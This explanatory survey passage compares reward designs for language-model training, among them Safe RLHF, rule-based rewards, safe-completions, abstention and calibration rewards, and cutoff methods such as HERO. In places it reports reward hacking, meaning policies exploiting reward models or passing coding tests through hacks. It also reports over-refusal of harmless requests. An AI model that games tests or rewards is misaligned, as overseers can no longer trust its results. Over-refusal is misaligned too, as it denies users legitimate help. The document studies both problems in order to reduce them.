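Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, built the requirement into the training objective. Annotators first labelled each answer safe or unsafe, counting it as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. They then compared pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. Annotators agreed with each other 69 per cent of the time on helpfulness and 67 per cent on safety, compared with 62 per cent when they gave a single overall preference.

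The helpfulness comparisons trained an ordinary reward model. The harmlessness judgements trained a *cost model*, which gives a higher score C to a more harmful answer. For a pair of answers, its loss is

loss = −ln σ( C(more harmful) − C(less harmful) ) − ln σ( s₁ · C₁ ) − ln σ( s₂ · C₂ )

where s is +1 for an answer labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe. The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss. The other two are the cross-entropy loss for pass-or-fail labels, which fixes the zero by moving unsafe answers above it and safe ones below. Zero is then the cost of an imaginary answer exactly on the boundary. The cost model put 96 per cent of test answers on the correct side of zero in the first round of training, but only about 85 per cent in the next two.

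Dai and colleagues wanted to maximise helpfulness while keeping the cost of every answer at or below zero. Reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee this for every possible answer, so they limited the average cost instead. Training then maximises

average reward − λ · ( average cost + d )

where d makes the limit stricter and the *multiplier* λ is the price of harm. After each update of the policy, λ changes according to

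ln λ(new) = ln λ + α · λ · ( average cost + d )

In the first round, λ started at 1, α was 0.01 and d was 0. An average cost of 2 would raise λ to 1.02, and an average cost of −2 would lower it to 0.98. The weight on harm, λ, therefore rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while it stays within it. In the second and third rounds, the average cost had to stay below −3.

A limit on the average cost allows individual answers to exceed it. Nine answers with a cost of −3 and one with a cost of 20 average −0.7, which satisfies a limit of zero. Very safe answers to harmless questions can therefore offset a dangerous answer to another question. At each point in training, the policy is also maximising helpfulness minus a harm score weighted by λ. If λ is 1, the manual about locks scores higher than the overview, and λ falls further when the rest of the policy's answers are safe. A developer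 could reduce this problem by setting the cost to 1 for unsafe answers and 0 for safe ones. The average cost would then be the share of unsafe answers, and making a safe answer even safer would not lower it.

Later methods replace the limit on average cost. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), HC-RLHF (2025) is designed to give a safety guarantee that holds with high probability, and RAD (2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies the original rule for λ to models that handle images as well as text.

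After three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers on the evaluation prompts fell from 53.08 to 2.45 per cent, a good result for a model of that period. Human judges also rated the model as more helpful. The improvement wasn't due to the constraint alone, because between rounds the researchers searched for prompts that produced harmful answers and added them to the training data.

Dai and colleagues also compared the adjustable λ with seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. Very high and very low weights improved one quality but worsened the other, and even the moderate weights of 1 and 2 did worse than the adjustable λ. This is a little surprising because, with a KL penalty, a fixed weight equal to λ's final value would have the same best policy as the constrained objective. The adjustable λ probably did better because it changed during training, or because the seven fixed weights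 missed a good value.

### Rules that add up to a score

A model can satisfy almost any limit on harm by refusing to answer. *Over-refusal* means refusing harmless requests, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. OpenAI tried to reduce harm without over-refusal by using rule-based rewards. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, broke a safety policy into simple statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "expresses an inability to comply". A language model estimated the probability that each statement was true. Rules then defined which combinations were ideal, less good or unacceptable for each kind of request.

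The reward was the ordinary helpfulness score plus a weighted sum of these probabilities. The researchers chose the weights by minimising

max( 0, 1 + reward(worse answer) − reward(better answer) )

over artificial answers to about 6,700 prompts. This loss is zero once the better answer leads by at least one point. The method therefore turns yes-or-no judgements into a ranking. On prompts unlike those used to fit the weights, a very high helpfulness score could still outweigh the points an answer loses for disallowed content.

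The researchers compared three models. The first was trained only on helpfulness data, the second on helpfulness data and human safety judgements, and the third on helpfulness data and the rules. The figures are percentages from human evaluators. The last column is the F1 score, a kind of average that is low if either of the other two figures is low.

| Training | Answers without disallowed content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 |
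|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6 | 98.1 | 95.8 |
| With human safety data | 100.0 | 84.7 | 91.7 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3 | 97.0 | 97.1 |

The rules gave the best balance as measured by F1, but F1 counts a percentage point of safety about as much as a percentage point of over-refusal. If the developer required at least 99 per cent of answers to be safe, only the model with human safety data would qualify. The difference in safety was larger on 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations. An automatic check found disallowed content in 4 per cent of the rule-trained model's answers and 0.2 per cent of answers from the model with human safety data.

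### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

In 2025, OpenAI moved away from the choice between complying and refusing. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, illustrate the problem with two requests for the same technical details about igniting fireworks from a distance. OpenAI's o3, which had learned when to refuse, answered one in full and refused the other, because the second sounded slightly more suspicious. Their new method, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, judges the answer instead of the apparent intention behind the question. The reward is

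reward = helpfulness × safety

The safety and helpfulness scores both lie between 0 and 1. Safety is 1 for an answer that fully follows the policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and in between for borderline cases. An answer can be helpful directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal and offering a safe alternative.

On these scales, suppose the overview about locks has a helpfulness of 0.5 and a safety of 1, so its reward is 0.5. The manual has a helpfulness of 0.9. If the grader judges it a definite violation, its reward is 0. If the grader judges it borderline and gives it a safety of 0.6, its reward is 0.54, which beats the overview. Multiplying the scores therefore makes safety a requirement only at the severe end of the scale. Against a fully safe answer, multiplication is never stricter than adding the two scores with equal weight. Here, addition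 would give both answers 1.5. The clearest advantage of multiplication is that it gives a refusal that offers no help a reward of 0, whereas addition gives it 1 because it is safe.

In a controlled experiment, Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise similar models, one to refuse and one with the new method, and tested them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The model trained with the new method was safer on *dual-use* prompts, which can serve harmless or harmful purposes, and about as safe on clearly harmless and clearly malicious ones. Among safe answers to malicious prompts, its average helpfulness was more than 1 point higher on a 1-to-4 scale. The gain on harmless prompts was small. A bare refusal scores 1, so less over-refusal would raise the average, but so would other improvements.

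Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy largely agreed. They rated 90 per cent of the new model's answers as safe, compared with 87 per cent for the refusal-trained model. They found the new model's answers more helpful in 53 per cent of comparisons and less helpful in 30 per cent. GPT-5 Thinking also did better than o3 on safety and helpfulness, but the two models differ in many other ways.

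The controlled experiment does not isolate the effect of graded safety. The new method also judges answers instead of intentions, gives credit for safe alternatives, and teaches the model three kinds of response before reinforcement learning begins. The helpfulness scale rewards safe alternatives too, so part of the gain on malicious prompts reflects what the training encouraged. A comparison that changed only the safety score, from graded to 0 or 1, would be more informative.

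Under OpenAI's revised policy, the model should still refuse if the user states a clear intention to cause harm, even when the information would normally be allowed. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work on safe answers that go beyond a bare refusal, but its own method keeps the boundary between answering and refusing and makes refusals more constructive.

### Violations of different severity

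A pass-or-fail safety score counts every violation equally, however harmful it is. Suppose one model gives unsafe answers 2 per cent of the time, each causing 1 unit of harm, and another gives them 1 per cent of the time, each causing 10 units. The second model has the better pass rate but causes five times as much harm on average.

The same problem affects training. When all the answers in a group are unsafe, a 0-or-1 reward gives GRPO nothing to learn from, even if one answer contains only a vague hint and another a complete recipe. A graded score can make the vague answer more likely, which is an improvement even though that answer is still unsafe.

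OpenAI's results on biology fit this argument. Yuan and colleagues rated the severity of unsafe answers to 620 prompts related to biological risks. Of o3's unsafe answers, 42.7 per cent carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7 per cent of GPT-5 Thinking's. A pass rate would not show this difference. The comparison is again between two very different models, but the controlled pair also showed a shift towards less severe failures across the wider set of prompts.

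A cutoff is most useful where a violation is easy to recognise and serious enough that no benefit could justify it. A developer can combine it with a graded score, requiring a minimum level of safety for an answer to count as acceptable while still training the model to make its failures milder. The boundary is less clear for dual-use questions, since the same facts may be harmless in a summary and dangerous in a detailed procedure. More answers to these questions therefore fall close to the cutoff, where small scoring errors do the most damage.

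### Where "I don't know" belongs

Honesty poses a different problem, because an answer can be correct, wrong or withheld. A pass-or-fail reward has only two values, so the developer has to decide whether "I don't know" counts as a pass or a fail.

A cutoff that counts "I don't know" as a fail rewards guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model three times for the birthday of one of the researchers, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. If a correct answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, a random date scores 1/365 on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. A model that always guesses therefore scores higher than an otherwise identical model that says "I don't know" when it is unsure.

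A model often has to guess if it is to give an answer, because some facts, such as birthdays, cannot be inferred from any pattern. Kalai and colleagues argue that if 20 per cent of birthdays appear only once in the training text, a model should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong before any further training. They argue that these errors persist because of later training and evaluation, since most benchmarks give no credit for admitting uncertainty. They want developers to change how the main benchmarks are scored, because adding a few tests for false statements would have too little effect.

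Partial credit alone does not stop a benchmark from rewarding guessing over abstaining. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that WildBench, which uses a ten-point scale, can still score "I don't know" below a fair answer with minor false statements. Whether guessing is rewarded depends on how the score for abstaining compares with the expected score for trying.

A penalty for wrong answers can set this comparison exactly. Suppose that a correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected reward for answering is

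p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

The average score from answering is above zero only if p, the probability of being right, is greater than the cutoff t. For t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. A model that is 80 per cent likely to be right gains 0.8 − 0.2 · 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering. At 70 per cent, it loses 0.2 points on average and should answer "I don't know".

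We can simplify this rule by adding t/(1 − t) to all three rewards and then multiplying them by 1 − t. A correct answer then earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0 and "I don't know" earns t. The best choices stay the same as long as the developer also multiplies β by 1 − t.

| Reward for "I don't know" (t) | Equivalent penalty for a wrong answer | Answering pays if the chance of being right is |
|---:|---:|---|
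| 0 | 0 | above 0% |
| 0.5 | 1 | above 50% |
| 0.75 | 3 | above 75% |
| 0.9 | 9 | above 90% |
| 1 | no finite penalty | never higher than for abstaining |

The ordinary correctness reward is the first row. Binary RAR, the pass-or-fail reward for factual accuracy, is close to the last, because it gives "I don't know" full marks. Neither alone suits a model that should answer when it is fairly sure, because that requires a third reward level between those for right and wrong answers.

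The middle level changes what GRPO reinforces. Suppose a group of eight contains two correct answers, four wrong ones and two that say "I don't know". Under the correctness reward, the group mean is 0.25, and training makes "I don't know" less likely, just like a wrong answer. If "I don't know" earns 0.75, the mean is 0.44, and training makes it more likely. This is the right direction because only a third of the attempted answers were correct. However, the model may learn to abstain every time on a difficult question. All the rewards are then equal, so training no longer encourages it to attempt an answer.

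### Rewards for stated confidence

A penalty builds one level of caution into the model, although a quiz player and a doctor need different ones. A developer can instead train the model to state its confidence, and let the user decide how much is enough. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, do this with Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR). The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. If a is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

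a − (q − a)²

The squared term is the *Brier score*, a proper scoring rule. At 90 per cent confidence, the reward is 0.99 for a correct answer and −0.81 for a wrong one. A wrong answer given with 10 per cent confidence gets only −0.01.

For an answer with a probability p of being correct, the average reward is highest when q equals p. The average penalty is then p(1 − p), which leaves

p − p(1 − p) = p²

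Since p² rises with p, the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct and stating its true chance of being right. Choosing an answer that is certainly wrong and reporting zero confidence earns 0.

The model's incentive to be correct depends on the scoring rule. If the developer uses the logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome, an answer with an even chance of being right earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. The model would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which earns 0. Damani and colleagues prove that the incentive to be correct can remain under other scoring rules if they are bounded.

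They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model would often have to be unsure. The table shows accuracy and calibration error, measured here as the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

| Training | Accuracy, same task | Calibration error, same task | Accuracy, six other tests | Calibration error, six other tests |
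|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR almost removed the calibration error on the training task while losing less than one percentage point of accuracy. On the other tests, the correctness reward made calibration worse than before training, while RLCR halved the original error to 0.21. That error is still large, so a cutoff at 75 per cent confidence could accept many answers that are right much less than 75 per cent of the time.

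### Separate rewards for the answer and the confidence

RLCR may reduce accuracy more on harder problems. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue that when a model is overconfident, parameter changes that improve its accuracy tend to conflict with those that improve its calibration. Their argument assumes that the model is more confident in correct answers than in wrong ones. It is consistent with the proof for RLCR, which shows where the combined reward is highest but not whether training gets there.

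Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO) rewards the reasoning and answer separately from the stated confidence. The reasoning and answer receive the usual 1 or 0 for correctness. The confidence reward is higher the closer the stated confidence is to a target that combines the correctness of that particular answer with the share of correct answers in its group. GRPO calculates separate advantages for the two parts of the output, so a badly chosen confidence does not make correct reasoning less likely.

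The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems and averaged the results over five tests. To keep the results comparable, the table uses the confidence each model states in words.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 46.4% | 0.435 |
| Correctness reward | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |

The model with the correctness reward reached 60.4 per cent when it did not have to state a confidence, so DCPO preserved the full gain in accuracy. DCPO's calibration was only slightly better than RLCR's, and the main difference was 4.3 points of accuracy. When the researchers kept the other parts of DCPO but combined the two rewards, accuracy fell to 57.3 per cent and the calibration error doubled to 0.258. This is more direct evidence for separating the rewards than the comparison with RLCR. Some of the tests are small, and all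 the mathematics results come from one model.

DCPO's confidence reward can make a model overconfident because it uses the plain distance from the target instead of a proper scoring rule. Suppose a model gets a question right 75 per cent of the time and cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones, and the target gives equal weight to the answer's correctness and the group's share of correct answers. The target is then 0.875 after a correct answer and 0.375 after a wrong one. The model minimises its average distance from the target by always stating 87.5 per cent confidence, which is too high. If the group's share were the only target, the best confidence would be 75 per cent. In the experiments, however, that version had a higher calibration error (0.209), perhaps because it helped the model less in distinguishing its good attempts from its bad ones.

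Anyone setting a cutoff on confidence needs a model that is calibrated and also more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones. A model that states 60 per cent for every answer and is right 60 per cent of the time is perfectly calibrated, but no cutoff can separate its correct answers from its wrong ones. In tests by Damani and colleagues, the model trained with the correctness reward had a 50 per cent chance of stating higher confidence for a correct answer than for a wrong one, which is no better than guessing. RLCR raised this to 69 per cent on the training task and 68 per cent on the other tests. A strict cutoff on the RLCR model's confidence would still withhold many correct answers and let some wrong ones through.

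## How is the cutoff set, and can it be combined with ranking?

Like a cutoff on stated confidence, a cutoff on a quality score rejects some good answers and accepts some bad ones. To balance these errors, a developer has to know what kind of answers score above each possible cutoff. The simplest way to find out is to label a sample of outputs and see how the share of acceptable ones changes with the score.

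### A fixed standard

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) describes such a check for harmlessness. The researchers used a public reward model to score answers from Zephyr-7B, a small chat model, and divided the score range of −36 to 0 into six equal bins. GPT-4 judged over 90 per cent of the answers that scored −12 or more to be harmless, so −12 could serve as the cutoff, though up to one passing answer in ten might still be harmful. The researchers put the same number of answers in every bin, whereas a real policy's answers would cluster in some bins, so its error rate could differ. If the reward model learned from comparisons, its scores also have no common zero across prompts, so −12 may be strict on one prompt and lenient on another.

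Raising the cutoff doesn't always improve accuracy much. In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) tried four cutoffs for a mathematics reward model on 750 answers to problems that are hard for software to mark. They also tested several rule-based verifiers, and the last row shows the best one.

| Scorer | Correct answers that pass | Passing answers that are correct |
|---|---:|---:|
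| Reward model, cutoff 1 | 91.7% | 67.7% |
| Reward model, cutoff 3 | 84.2% | 72.7% |
| Reward model, cutoff 5 | 73.8% | 76.6% |
| Reward model, cutoff 7 | 62.4% | 78.5% |
| Rule-based verifier | 68.4% | 100.0% |

Raising the cutoff from 1 to 7 rejected another 29 of every 100 correct answers, yet more than a fifth of the passing answers were still wrong. The verifier rejected fewer correct answers than the strictest cutoff did, and a smaller share of the answers it passed were wrong, so improving the scorer helped more here than adjusting the cutoff.

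Comparing each answer with a reference answer to the same prompt solves the problem that reward scores have no fixed zero, but the standard then depends on which reference answer the developer picks. If the developer picks a random output of the reference model, one prompt in ten will get a reference answer from the top tenth of that model's outputs, and fewer than a tenth of its outputs will pass on that prompt. Using the median score of several outputs makes the standard steadier.

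### The point where more reward stops helping

A developer can also look for the score at which the scorer stops being a useful guide. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, call this the *proxy point*. Their method, constrained RLHF, trains a policy to reach that score and stay there.

The experiments used GPT-2, an old and small model, to write the next line of an everyday conversation. One reward measured how closely the wording matched the real next line, and another measured whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question. An average of other measures of text quality and diversity stood in for human judgement.

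To find the proxy points, the researchers trained policies on one reward at a time, without a KL penalty, and plotted the evaluation score against the reward. The score rose and then fell, and the reward at its peak was the proxy point. Because the two rewards were correlated, they also fitted a surface to all the results and used its highest point to set joint targets for the two rewards. They then trained a new policy to stay as close as possible to the reference model while its average rewards equalled the targets. The weight on each reward adjusts during training, much as λ does in Safe RLHF, but it can also turn negative and push down a reward that has overshot its target.

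This version had the best final evaluation score. A version that required the rewards only to reach the targets came close, but its intent reward kept rising past the proxy point. Both beat ordinary PPO, even though the researchers used ten runs to choose PPO's fixed weights, the same number they used to find the proxy points. Lowering the targets by 10 per cent made the policy improve faster at first but level off at a lower score. When the targets were 10 per cent higher, the policy optimised the rewards past the point where they were useful, and the final result was also worse.

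The method needs an evaluation that developers trust, and the search for targets takes many runs. Moskovitz and colleagues shortened the search by adjusting the targets during a single run, guided by occasional evaluations. They warn that this search was fairly easy because there were only two rewards and the range of sensible targets was small. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) later adapted constrained RLHF as a baseline for a single reward model built on a language model, and again located the proxy point with a gold model. The targets apply to average scores, so individual answers can still score far above them.

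### Matching human demonstrations

Rita, Strub and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, take the target from human answers, so they don't have to search for a peak. For each prompt, the reward model scores a human demonstration y_d and the policy's answer y. The reward is

r_new(y) = −( r(y) − r(y_d) )²

This reward, called Reward Calibration from Demonstration (RCfD), sets a target instead of a pass mark, so it penalises overshooting as much as falling short by the same amount. If a human explanation of the Moon's phases scores 1.0, answer A gets a reward of 0, B gets −0.01, D gets −0.25 and C gets −0.64. With β at 0.1, the best policy gives D only 0.2 per cent of the probability, compared with 2.8 per cent in the filtered model, because D's score is too high. But RCfD also penalises an answer that really is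 better than the demonstration, and it gives the maximum reward to a bad answer that the reward model happens to score at 1.0.

In one test, a model with 7 billion parameters learned to write film reviews that a classifier would rate as positive. Training on the plain score without a KL penalty led to nearly maximal rewards but very unnatural text. RCfD produced reviews about as natural as those of a model fine-tuned on the demonstrations, and more of them were positive. A well-chosen KL penalty also worked, but small changes in β drastically affected the results.

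A second test, on summarising Reddit posts, shows that answers can match the demonstrations' score but differ in other ways. With RCfD, the average score was 4.17, close to the demonstrations' 4.14, but the summaries averaged 138 tokens (word fragments) and the human ones averaged 40. When Rita and colleagues gave length its own target, the average fell to 39 tokens and the score was 4.23. Tuning a weight on length by hand gave summaries of 50 tokens that an AI judge rated equally close to the human ones overall, so the main gain from RCfD was less tuning. This test gives little evidence about over-optimisation, because optimising the plain score without a KL penalty didn't lead to worse summaries either.

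### A cutoff that moves with the policy

Developers can also set the cutoff at a percentile of the current outputs, for example by keeping the top 10 per cent of each batch and fine-tuning on them. This needs no labels and always leaves some outputs to train on. A single round of this is a quantilizer, with the usual limit on harm. But if developers repeat the process with the new policy's outputs, the cutoff rises each time.

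Suppose that the policy learns to reproduce exactly the outputs it was trained on, in the right proportions, and generates nothing new. Keeping the top 10 per cent three times then keeps the best thousandth of the original outputs:

| Round | Share of original outputs kept | Most that any output's probability can grow | D's share in the Moon example |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 10% | 10 times | 20% |
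| 2 | 1% | 100 times | 100% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1,000 times | 100% |

In the first round, D makes up 2 per cent of the outputs, and the top tenth consists of all of D and some of A. D then makes up 20 per cent of the new policy's outputs, so it fills the whole top tenth in the second round. With a fixed cutoff of 0.8, D would rise to 2.8 per cent after the first round and stay there, because every output would already pass.

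After three rounds, the policy's outputs rank on average at the 99.95th percentile of the original ones, slightly above the best of 1,000 draws. The developer used a pass-or-fail rule in every round, but the overall effect is that of ranking. A real model also generates new outputs, so the fractions will not be exact, but each round still favours outputs that score higher than those from the round before.

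*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* mentions a 2023 proposal by Dong and colleagues to fine-tune a model on its highest-reward samples. Repeating this step on fresh samples tends to raise the cutoff each round. A developer could instead choose the cutoffs in advance, such as 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. If each round reproduces the filtered model exactly, the result is the same as filtering once at 0.8, so the developer knows where the process will end. The intermediate rounds reduce the number of samples needed. If one in 1,000 of the original model's outputs reaches the final cutoff, and a tenth pass at each of the three stages, each training example takes about ten draws instead of 1,000.

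A reference answer can also change during training. If an answer has to beat a fresh output of the current policy, about half the answers pass however good the policy becomes, and training keeps pushing the score up. MARA's cutoff for chat, an upper percentile of each batch, also rises as the policy's scores rise. Adjusting a cutoff during training is safer when the adjustment depends on independent evidence. In the single-run search by Moskovitz and colleagues, for example, a target could also be lowered if evaluation results got worse.

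### Too low and too high

A fixed cutoff can still be too high or too low. Suppose 0.2 per cent of a model's outputs are hacks that pass at any cutoff, and the cutoff determines how many of the other outputs pass. The table shows how common hacks are in the filtered model, and how many groups of eight would give GRPO no training signal at the start.

| Other outputs that pass | Hacks among passing outputs | Groups without a signal |
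|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% | 0.2% | 43% |
| 50% | 0.4% | 1% |
| 10% | 2% | 42% |
| 1% | 17% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 67% | 98% |

With the most lenient cutoff, hacks are rare, but training can only remove the worst tenth of outputs and gives no incentive to improve the rest. With the strictest, every output fails in nearly all groups, and two-thirds of the few that pass are hacks. Dymetman's formula linking β to the pass rate can correct for a low pass rate, but it doesn't change the share of hacks among the passes.

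The same cutoff can suit one model and not another. *Document Reconstruction Unlocks Scalable Long-Context RLVR* (2026) trained models to restore the order of passages from a long document, and compared partial credit with a reward of 1 for a perfect order and 0 for anything else. On RULER, a test of how well models handle long texts, the two rewards gave similar results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but the all-or-nothing reward did much worse for a version of Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers suspect that rewards came too rarely for stable training. With eight passages, a random order has a 1 in 40,320 chance of being correct.

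Partial credit makes rewards more frequent but doesn't necessarily prevent hacking. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) compares two coding rewards, one given only when a program passes every test and the other proportional to the number of tests passed. Hacking spread slightly later with partial credit, but the difference was not statistically significant, and hacking reached almost the same level by the end.

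The researchers attribute the small delay to the lower advantage that early hacks received. If one output in a group of eight is a hack that passes every test and the others get 0, GRPO gives the hack an advantage of 2.65. If the others get partial credit from 0.2 to 0.8 in equal steps, its advantage is 1.75. The lower advantage slows the hack's spread, but the hack still earns the highest reward.

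### Ranking inside fixed bands

A developer can keep a strict cutoff and still avoid groups without a signal by ranking answers separately on each side of it. Hybrid Ensemble Reward Optimization (HERO), the method that Tao and colleagues propose, does this with a verifier and a reward model. The verifier first divides a group into passes and fails. HERO then rescales the reward model's scores within each set to a number s, which is 0 for the lowest score and 1 for the highest, and uses it to place each answer in a narrow band:

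reward for a fail = −w + 2w · s, and reward for a pass = 1 − w + 2w · s

With w at 0.05, failing answers score between −0.05 and 0.05, and passing answers score between 0.95 and 1.05. Every failing answer therefore scores at least 0.9 below every passing one, however much the reward model overrates it. If the verifier fails D for its wrong explanation of the Moon's phases, D's high reward model score can raise it no further than the top of the lower band.

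The bands also limit the damage if the verifier wrongly accepts D. With β at 0.1, the best policy under the bands gives D a probability of 6.6 per cent, compared with 2.8 per cent under a 0-or-1 reward and 85 per cent under the plain score.

GRPO weakens this protection because it enlarges small gaps between rewards. When every answer in a group passes, the reward model's ranking therefore affects training at full strength, however narrow the band is. The HERO paper presents the signal from such groups as a benefit, but it also brings back the pressure to exploit the reward model, and the paper's Qwen runs had no KL penalty to limit that.

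The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B-Base, in per cent. All the models trained on mathematics problems, either only those that software can mark easily or only those that it can't. A starting model that had only been fine-tuned on its own correct solutions scored 48.2 on the easily marked tests and 47.1 on the others.

| Training problems | Reward | Easily marked tests | Hard-to-mark tests |
|---|---|---:|---:|
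| Easy to mark | Reward model | 56.4 | 54.6 |
| Easy to mark | Verifier | 58.3 | 57.1 |
| Easy to mark | HERO | 62.0 | 66.3 |
| Hard to mark | Reward model | 55.1 | 53.7 |
| Hard to mark | Verifier | 47.4 | 54.2 |
| Hard to mark | HERO | 56.8 | 56.5 |

HERO did best in every row, although its lead was much smaller on problems that are hard to mark. With those problems, training on the verifier alone left the score on easily marked tests slightly below the starting model's, as one would expect when almost no answer meets the standard. The researchers selected these problems because generated solutions failed the automatic check, so some may have been difficult to solve rather than hard to mark. With a weaker 8-billion-parameter model trained on easily marked problems, HERO beat the better alternative by about 2 points on both kinds of test.

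The bands seem to matter more than simply using two scorers. When Tao and colleagues added the verifier's reward and the reward model's score in three proportions, the best mixture reached only 58.7 per cent on the easily marked tests, about the same as the verifier alone. In one run that used only the reward model on hard-to-mark problems, its average score rose from below 5 to over 30 in 100 steps, while accuracy on a standard mathematics test fell from about 75 per cent to below 20.

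Most of HERO's benefit seems to come from ranking the fails. Giving all passes the same reward but grading the fails raised accuracy from 59.4 to 61.4 per cent on the easily marked tests and from 62.2 to 68.4 per cent on a hard-to-mark test. This makes sense because the rejected answers include correct ones that the verifier failed to recognise and partly correct ones that a policy can learn from. The complete method reached 62.0 and 73.2 per cent. The extra 4.8 points on the second test correspond to 12 of its 250 problems, so they may be partly due to chance. The paper shows that the reward model usually scores correct answers above incorrect ones, but not that it scores the better of two correct answers higher.

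HERO also gives more weight to prompts on which the reward model's scores vary widely, and this reportedly helped. In ordinary GRPO, however, a weight shared by the whole group would cancel when the algorithm divides by the standard deviation, so the reported gain must come from a different version of the algorithm or from random variation.

### One goal to maximise, others to satisfy

When answers are judged on several qualities, a developer can maximise one and require the others only to reach a certain level. Safe RLHF does this during training. SITAlign, the method in *Bounded Rationality for LLMs*, does it while the model writes, so users can change the required levels without retraining.

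At each step, SITAlign completes the answer from each of the most probable next tokens to estimate the final scores. It then calculates how much weight each requirement needs and chooses the next token by combining the scores with the original model's probabilities. If the expected harmlessness is already high enough, its weight is zero and helpfulness is the only score used.

The paper reports that SITAlign met the harmlessness cutoff and beat an existing method for combining several goals by 22.3 per cent in helpfulness, measured by how often GPT-4 judged its answers at least as good. When the cutoff was on humour instead, the advantage was about 10 per cent. A single answer can still miss the cutoff, because the cutoff applies to the expected score, and both that score and the weights are estimates. Checking each finished answer against the cutoff would catch the failures that the scorer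 can recognise.

The method also takes a lot of computation. With ten candidate tokens, two scores and a 200-token answer, it needs at least 4,000 trial completions. The cutoff applies only to harmlessness, and the policy still maximises helpfulness, so it can exploit any flaw in the helpfulness scorer.

### Pairs that stop contributing

A cutoff can also limit how far training separates two answers. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *RePO*, apply this to methods such as DPO, which train the policy directly on pairs. Their margin M is the difference between the average log-probability per token of the chosen answer and that of the rejected one. The loss is

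loss = max( 0, γ − M )

Each pair contributes equally to training until its margin reaches γ, and then stops contributing. But the usual logistic loss keeps widening the margin beyond γ.

RePO's cutoff applies to the difference between two answers, so a pair of poor answers can reach it as easily as a pair of good ones. It also allows a very strong preference for the chosen answer. With γ at 0.4, training on a pair of 100-token answers stops only when the chosen one is e⁴⁰ (about 10¹⁷) times as probable as the rejected one. The cutoff may therefore reduce over-optimisation without preserving much variety.

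In one run with γ at 0.4, the share of pairs past the cutoff rose from 48 to 58 per cent between steps 200 and 400. Wu and colleagues compared RePO with eight other methods on AlpacaEval 2, using length-adjusted win rates. In four settings, RePO beat the best alternative by 0.2 to 2.9 percentage points. Performance rose with γ up to a point and then fell, which resembles the pattern Gao and colleagues observed in the gold score. Starting with a large γ and lowering it during training worked better than keeping it fixed. These tests used preference pairs collected beforehand, so they don't show how RePO would work if the policy kept generating new answers.

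### Which combination suits which task?

For a task with one right answer, such as a calculation, the verifier should set the cutoff, and all correct answers can get the same reward. If too few attempts pass, the developer can rank the failures in a narrow band below the passes, as HERO does. Ranking the correct answers as well adds little unless clarity or length also matters.

When many answers are equally good, as with explanations or story ideas, ranking the ones that pass the cutoff mostly adds the judges' tie-breaking habits to the reward. A fixed cutoff based on labelled examples, together with a KL penalty, suits these tasks better. Developers can take the target from human demonstrations if they would be content with answers of about that quality. Where several qualities matter, it is sensible to require a minimum level of most of them and maximise only one that can be scored reliably.

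Some tasks have no natural ceiling on quality. For example, a program can almost always be faster, and software can measure its speed, so a developer can require programs to pass every test and then rank those that pass by running time. This is safe only if the tests are thorough, because a program that skips part of the work may be the fastest.

If a reward model has to judge quality, ranking outputs above a minimum standard is useful only while the ranking stays accurate near the top of the scale. The developer should stop at the proxy point and collect new judgements before going further. A KL penalty is still necessary, since Wang and colleagues conclude in their survey of reward hacking that reshaping the reward cannot by itself withstand very strong optimisation.
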